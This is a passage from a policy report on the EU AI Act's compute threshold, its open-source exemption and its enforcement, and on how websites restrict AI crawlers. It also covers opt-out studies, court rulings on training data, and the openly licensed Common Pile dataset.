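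If a modifier crosses the threshold, it normally must document only its own changes and the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models. The Commission says few modifications are this large today, but expects the number to grow as companies spend more on altering other people's models.

### Is computation a good measure of danger?

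Training computation is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins and because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number. It also roughly tracks general ability, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy.

The 10²⁵-operation threshold works less well as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model is used to train a smaller one, creates a similar gap because a provider does not have to count the computation used to train the teacher. A company could spend 10²⁶ operations on a closed model, then use it to train a much smaller open one that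 stays under 10²⁵.

Specialised models are another gap. Evo 2 can write new DNA sequences, but its range of tasks is too narrow for it to clearly count as a general-purpose model, so its training computation hardly matters under these rules. Governor Newsom made much the same objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

The threshold covers a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but as of April 2026 it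 had not committed to doing so.

Raising the computation threshold would relieve companies with ordinary models, but it would also miss dangerous models that need less computation. It would be better to use computation to decide which models the AI Office examines first, and tests of dangerous abilities to decide which ones stay in the strict group. The Commission's power to add smaller models to that group would help, if its staff could test enough of them.

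### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

One complaint is that the law counts models as open source even when outsiders cannot rebuild them. inno3's *Open source and AI* calls the Act's definition minimal and warns of "open washing", in which companies advertise models as open while restricting their use. The guidelines partly address this by excluding restrictive licences, but they cannot make developers publish the training data. The Open Source Initiative wrote to the Commission about the problem in April 2025, in *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*.

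Özcan and colleagues worry about a two-tier system in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones do not. On paper the Act avoids this, because its safety duties depend on systemic risk, not the licence. The danger is greater in practice, because a regulator can check how a company monitors its own service but has little to inspect once the weights are public.

Waiving the requirement to appoint an EU representative seems harder to justify. A representative gives the authorities somebody in Europe to contact. Without one, they may struggle to enforce even the copyright duties against a company in Beijing or San Francisco. Appointing one is a small expense for a company that can afford to train a large model, though it could be a burden for a university group.

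The opposite complaint is that the exemption excludes developers who need some income. A European start-up that gave its weights to everyone but charged the largest companies would lose the exemption, even though its model would be just as transparent as one released under the MIT licence. The exemption also does not cover the most capable open models, which businesses most want as an alternative to closed services.

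The first half of this complaint is stronger. The documents are supposed to be unnecessary when a model is transparent, so it is odd for the waiver to depend on whether a very large customer pays. But the strict duties for powerful models should not depend on the licence, because a criminal can misuse free model weights as easily as paid ones.

### The digital omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the digital omnibus. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list changes to the open-source exemption or the 10²⁵ threshold among the main amendments. The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

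Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems, including open-source image generators, that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that people can easily use this way without "significant technical modification" if the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions.

It is unclear whether switching off a filter in downloaded software would count as a significant modification. If it does not, developers may have to make image models that cannot produce such pictures even without the filter. That would be much stricter than anything the Act requires of ordinary open language models.

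### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models. It can demand information, test models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's gpt-oss does not get this grace period because it was released three days after the cutoff.

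The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft, what access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

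The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many had published open weights. But the second group of questions concerns the duties that open-source developers still have. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

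The AI Office may not have enough staff to do much more than this. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and has to deal with a growing number of models above the threshold.

### How foreign developers have responded

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, while X signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

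A developer can also try to avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from its release. Meta's Llama 4 licence already withheld rights from companies and individuals based in the EU. If a company builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it may make a small business responsible for a model whose training it knows little about.

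No Chinese model developer signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, as 虎嗅网 reported in August. Chinese companies that cooperate closely with European regulators may run into China's export controls, while those that stay away face higher compliance costs and have less say in the rules.

European businesses are adopting Chinese open models. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product-design software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek. The American order that shut down Fable 5 in June also made Europeans more worried about relying on closed foreign services. If the Commission enforces the Act strictly against Chinese developers, it may drive away the models that these businesses see as protection against another shutdown. But if it is lenient because Europe needs the models, companies that have paid to comply will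 reasonably question why they had to.

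## The public web as training data: who may close it

The EU requires developers to respect publishers' opt-outs from AI training, even if the model is open source. Publishers want an opt-out because developers took much of their training text from websites written for people to read. A site owner who now objects can close a page to new visitors but can't recall the copies others have already made, much like a developer who regrets publishing a model's weights.

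### How web pages became training data

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages by following links from one page to the next. Search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has run one since 2008 and gives away its collection of hundreds of billions of pages. Developers of language models removed duplicates and junk from this collection and trained their models on the rest.

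Sites give crawlers instructions in robots.txt, a text file that dates from 1994. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site each should stay out of. A newspaper can ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training text, to stay away entirely while still admitting Google's search crawler. But the file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it or give a false name. In August 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, accused the AI search company Perplexity of fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had blocked its crawler (Chowdhury, 2026, *terms.txt*).

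Most website owners used to welcome crawlers because search engines sent them readers. AI companies send far fewer. Cloudflare publishes the ratio of pages a company's crawlers fetch to visits the company sends back. In mid-2026 the ratio was about 5 for Google, 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic, whose ratio had been 286,000 in January 2025. These figures may overstate the imbalance, since many visits from apps go uncounted and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers. But any overstatement would have to be enormous to explain the gap of several hundredfold between Google and Anthropic.

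### How much has closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how sites were responding. It covered the 2,000 sites that contributed most to each of three widely used collections of training text, all built from Common Crawl, plus 10,000 sites chosen at random from those that appear in all three. It used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps old versions of web pages, to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely shut out at least one crawler belonging to a leading AI company, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive.

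Sites had restricted about 1% of the text by mid-2023 and 5 to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year. For news sites, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google announced names for their AI crawlers, which let site owners block them by name.

About 4.5% of sites blocked crawlers called "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its own, but did not block its real crawler. Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt and restricted 45% of the text in one of the collections, but most crawlers do not read them.

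Later studies counted sites rather than text, so their figures do not continue this series. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most popular websites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. The newest study, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), covers 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

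| Study | Date | Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | Top million worldwide | 10.6% (GPTBot) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | August–September 2025 | Top thousand worldwide | 25.2% (GPTBot) |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | 3,369 reputable news sites | 60.0% (at least one AI crawler) |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | 710 misinformation sites | 9.1% (at least one AI crawler) |
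| Lawenda | October 2026 | Ordinary sites in five countries | 0.7% to 3.8%, depending on the country |

Popular and carefully edited sites are closing to crawlers, while most of the web is not. If crawlers obey the restrictions, the text they can still collect will contain less journalism and a larger share of everything else, including misinformation. None of these studies measured whether models got worse as a result.

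### Who decides to opt out

EU copyright law lets companies mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has objected in machine-readable form. Lawenda found that about three quarters of the objections in the Czech Republic and Slovakia came from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops for its customers. In August or September 2026, Shoptet began adding a default line to the shops' robots.txt files that allows search but not training. Shopkeepers can change the setting.

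Whether a site opts out of use as training data depends heavily on its platform's default. When a platform opts out for its customers, 60 to 95% of their sites carry the objection, compared with at most 2.1% when customers have to switch it on themselves. A Czech seller of garden furniture, for example, has probably never thought about the matter, so little can be inferred about the seller's wishes from whether the site carries an objection. It is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

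The owner of a site often did not create its content. Reddit's users write its comments, but Reddit sells access to them. In 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, argued in a statement supporting Cloudflare's blocking tools that any platform should have a say in who takes its content and for what purpose, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare says AI companies have been scraping content without limits*.

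### Strain on free collections

Crawlers have hurt some of the institutions that most want people to copy their material. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gives away its articles and images. *Mining the commons*, an article in a policy journal, reports a 50% increase since January 2024 in bandwidth for the foundation's images and video. In The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, the foundation blamed the increase on programs that collect pictures for AI models.

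Bots account for 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to Wikimedia's engineers. People mostly read popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those on servers near readers. Bots that try to copy the whole site also request obscure pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

University repositories, which offer research papers and theses for free, have far less money to handle this traffic. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports that more than 90% of the 66 members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) that replied to a survey had encountered aggressive bots. The worst-affected members were probably the most likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. Some of the traffic looks much like a deliberate attack. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory describes bots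 that change their names at random and get stuck in loops, requesting thousands of links that lead nowhere.

Museums, libraries and archives had similar trouble. The Museums Association's *AI scraper bots are disrupting online collections, report finds* (2025) describes a survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a group that studies open cultural collections. Many respondents noticed the bots only when their collections went offline.

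Some repositories responded by restricting all automated access. Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* notes that this also shut out the indexes and directories that help scholars find papers. This nearly defeats the purpose of a repository, because hardly anyone finds a thesis by browsing a university's website. Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* reports that COAR has since published a guide to the available defences and concluded that there is no "silver bullet".

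### Who else a block shuts out

AI companies use Common Crawl's collection, but so do linguists, historians and small developers who cannot afford to crawl the web themselves. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler keeps its pages out of the collection for all of these users. Longpre and colleagues found that sites that blocked any other crawler in their study also blocked Common Crawl's crawler 83% of the time and the Internet Archive's 32% of the time. Some owners forbid every crawler instead of adding each new one to a list.

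Archives are a particular problem because a company blocked by a site can get the same pages from an archive. Reddit gave this reason in August 2025 when it began blocking the Wayback Machine from most of its site. The block may well have worked against AI companies, but it will also leave future historians with much less of Reddit to read.

The blocks also distort research on how common blocking is. Sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler mostly disappear from lists built on its data. Lawenda compared such a list with a random sample of 10,000 Slovak domains from the national registry and found that 2.9% of sites on the list opted out, against 4.3% in the sample. A researcher using only the list would have underestimated the opt-out rate by about a third.

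Large companies lose least when websites restrict crawling, because they have old copies, their own crawlers and money for licences. A university group that wants to train an open model in 2026 has to start with what is still available, and if it obeys robots.txt, it will have less data than a competitor that does not.

### A better way to object

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on clearer signals. The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) lets a site state whether its content may be used to train models that generate text, images or other material and, separately, whether it may be used in search that links back to the source. A site would publish "train-ai=n, search=y" to allow search but not training. If two statements about the same page conflict, the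 stricter one applies.

This would let owners object to a use without having to keep track of crawlers' names. But most sites have expressed no preference, and the draft treats their preference as "unknown". It doesn't tell developers what to do about those sites, so the old argument over whether silence means consent continues. The draft also has no separate category for research or archiving.

In November 2025 the working group described itself as "back to square one" after failing to agree on an earlier draft, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). It then removed many of the disputed terms and aimed to finish in August 2026, but the main sections of that month's draft still lacked consensus. The group's charter excludes enforcement and any auditing of what companies train on.

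Even an agreed signal must be readable by crawlers. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded a photograph while building a free image dataset. The picture agency's terms forbade automated copying, but they were written in ordinary prose, which the court did not accept as machine-readable by the standards of 2021. The answer might be different now that language models can read such terms.

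### Blocking and charging

Cloudflare can block crawlers rather than just ask them to stay away, because requests pass through its network before they reach a customer's site. But some companies use one crawler for both search and training. In July 2026, *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) announced that from 15 September, Cloudflare customers who blocked training would also block these mixed crawlers, including Google's. A small business would then have had to choose between appearing in Google's results and keeping its text out of AI models.

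Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that Cloudflare had abandoned its plan to block Googlebot on those sites. It instead labelled Apple, Google and Microsoft "Accountable", because they offer a way to refuse training without leaving search or have promised one by a set date. Microsoft plans to have Bing honour the robots.txt rule from early 2027. Other mixed crawlers stay blocked on sites that refuse training.

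Three of the largest companies therefore again face a request in robots.txt instead of the planned barrier, but a company that broke its promise could lose the label and, with it, access to a large part of the web. Site owners get most of what they wanted, since 17% of those on Cloudflare's network restrict training and fewer than 1% want to keep search engines out, according to Cloudflare. The 17% is much higher than Lawenda's figure, perhaps partly because blocks inside the network don't appear in a site's public files. But one private company now sets the initial terms for much of the web, and it can change them in eleven weeks.

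Cloudflare has also tried charging crawlers. Under Pay Per Crawl, which it has been testing since July 2025, a crawler that requests a page is quoted a price and receives the page if it pays. In July 2026 the company began experimenting with paying publishers when their content appears in an AI answer, because the number of pages fetched is a poor measure of their value. Paying per appearance suits AI search better than training, because a model that learned grammar and history from a newspaper does not cite it, so nobody can count those uses.

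Chowdhury proposes an open alternative that would free sites from depending on Cloudflare. Any site could publish prices for each purpose, including research and archiving, and check a crawler's signature itself. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system could not control what a company does with a page after receiving it.

### What the courts have decided

All these tools are based on the assumption that developers need permission, or at least should respect a refusal. In the United States, whether they legally need permission depends largely on fair use, an exception to copyright that takes into account how the copier uses a work and whether the copying harms the market for it.

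| Case | What the developer did | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US, February 2025) | Used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival search tool | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, June 2025) | Trained on books, some bought and scanned, others from pirate sites | Training was fair use; keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, June 2025) | Trained Llama on books from pirate sites | Fair use, because these authors had not proved harm to their market |
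| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK, November 2025) | Trained an image model outside Britain, partly on Getty's photographs | The model's weights are not an infringing copy |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, November 2025) | Trained models that could reproduce song lyrics | Lyrics memorised in the weights are copies |

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, to settle the first of the two book cases. The payment was for pirating the books, not for training on them, so it gives little protection to a blogger whose pages anyone can read for free. The Meta ruling was also narrower than it looks. Judge Vince Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but he faulted the plaintiffs for arguing this badly.

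The British and German courts disagreed about whether weights can contain copies. This matters for open models because, if they can, a developer that publishes weights distributes those copies with every download. OpenAI can filter lyrics out of ChatGPT's answers, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot impose a filter on people who download it.

### Consent, commons and competition

Authors and publishers want to be asked and paid. Roger Lynch, chief executive of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, welcomed Cloudflare's blocking in 2025 as a step towards "permission and partnership". Their best argument is that AI answers can replace the pages they were built from. The Pew Research Center found in March 2025 that Americans clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of Google visits when an AI summary appeared, and in 15% when none did. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused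 the difference. People may get summaries more often for questions that need less reading.

Open-knowledge groups worry more about how the defences will affect everyone else. In *AI Preferences Signaling*, a draft with a co-author from the Internet Archive, Badii, Bailey and Levy (2025) asked the IETF group to consider the people who use information as well as those who publish it. Some are also uneasy about payment for data. In January 2026 Wikimedia announced agreements, on undisclosed financial terms, that give Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity Wikipedia's data faster and in larger volumes than they could get by crawling. *Mining the commons* compares this to enclosure, the fencing off of shared land for private gain.

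The comparison to enclosure seems too harsh, because Wikimedia sells convenient delivery and anyone can still copy the articles for free. A better example of enclosure is the news sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found blocking every popular AI crawler except one, whose owner had paid for a licence.

Such deals support the developers' main economic argument. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money in many AI companies, told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a company worth billions might manage to license its training data but start-ups would be shut out. This is self-interested and also largely true. It is a stronger objection to exclusive or secret licences than to payment as such, because publishers could offer the same terms to everyone and charge small developers less. (Developers have their own limits on openness, as their complaints about distillation show.)

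Privacy authorities focus on the people a page describes, who may not have written it or own it. In 2024, more than a dozen of them jointly declared that privacy law still covers personal information that is publicly accessible, and that websites must protect it from unlawful scraping. In their view, closing part of the web can therefore be a legal obligation. The same year, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a developer may sometimes train on personal data without consent, but held that the resulting model is not automatically anonymous. Whether a website opts out does not settle whether training on the personal data it hosts is lawful, since a forum can allow crawlers without asking the people its members discuss.

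### Secrecy about training data

Developers used to describe their training data fairly openly. Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed the sources of its training data, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July, several authors sued Meta and used that list as evidence. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published eleven days later, described the data only as coming from publicly available sources.

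Eleven days is too short for that lawsuit to have caused the change, though other developers had already been sued. There were also other motives for secrecy. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld the details of GPT-4's data in March 2023. But Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, wrote in 2025 that copyright suits had barely changed what companies train on but had greatly reduced what they disclose, and that researchers at some companies blamed the suits for their inability to publish. Publishing an exact list of training data gives every rightholder on it a reason to consider suing, when they would otherwise have to guess whether their work was used.

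Secrecy about training data also harms people with no interest in copyright. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claim to have removed hazardous material, for example, without seeing the data. Much of what the public knows about the pirated books came from evidence in court, but lawsuits take years and cover only the companies somebody sues. The summaries that the EU requires are quicker but too general for most such checks. Letting independent auditors examine the full data in confidence would help safety research more, without requiring developers to publish evidence against themselves.

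### Training on openly licensed text

Another way to avoid objections is to train only on text that anyone may reuse. In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues, working with EleutherAI, published the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including old books, research papers, government documents, computer code and Wikipedia. Its standard is stricter than that of most "open" datasets, which anyone can download even though their compilers lack the rights to some of the text.

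The team trained two models with 7 billion weights on the openly licensed text. They performed about as well as the same-sized versions of Meta's first two Llama models, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. The team's models were relatively good at academic subjects and programming, and weaker on tests of everyday common sense. The team suspected this was because the training data contained too few blogs about hobbies and sport, which rarely carry an open licence.

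This shows that a useful model can be trained without contested material, but not that a leading one can. The larger of the two training runs used 2 trillion tokens and had to repeat some of the text, while developers now train even fairly small models on 36 trillion. Open licences also have some problems. Many require credit to the author, which a model cannot easily give, and people sometimes upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant.

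Much of the Common Pile also comes from Wikipedia and free collections of research, the kind of sites that crawlers have been overloading. This gives developers who want uncontested text a practical reason to help pay for the sites' servers, and to download ready-made copies instead of crawling the sites again.
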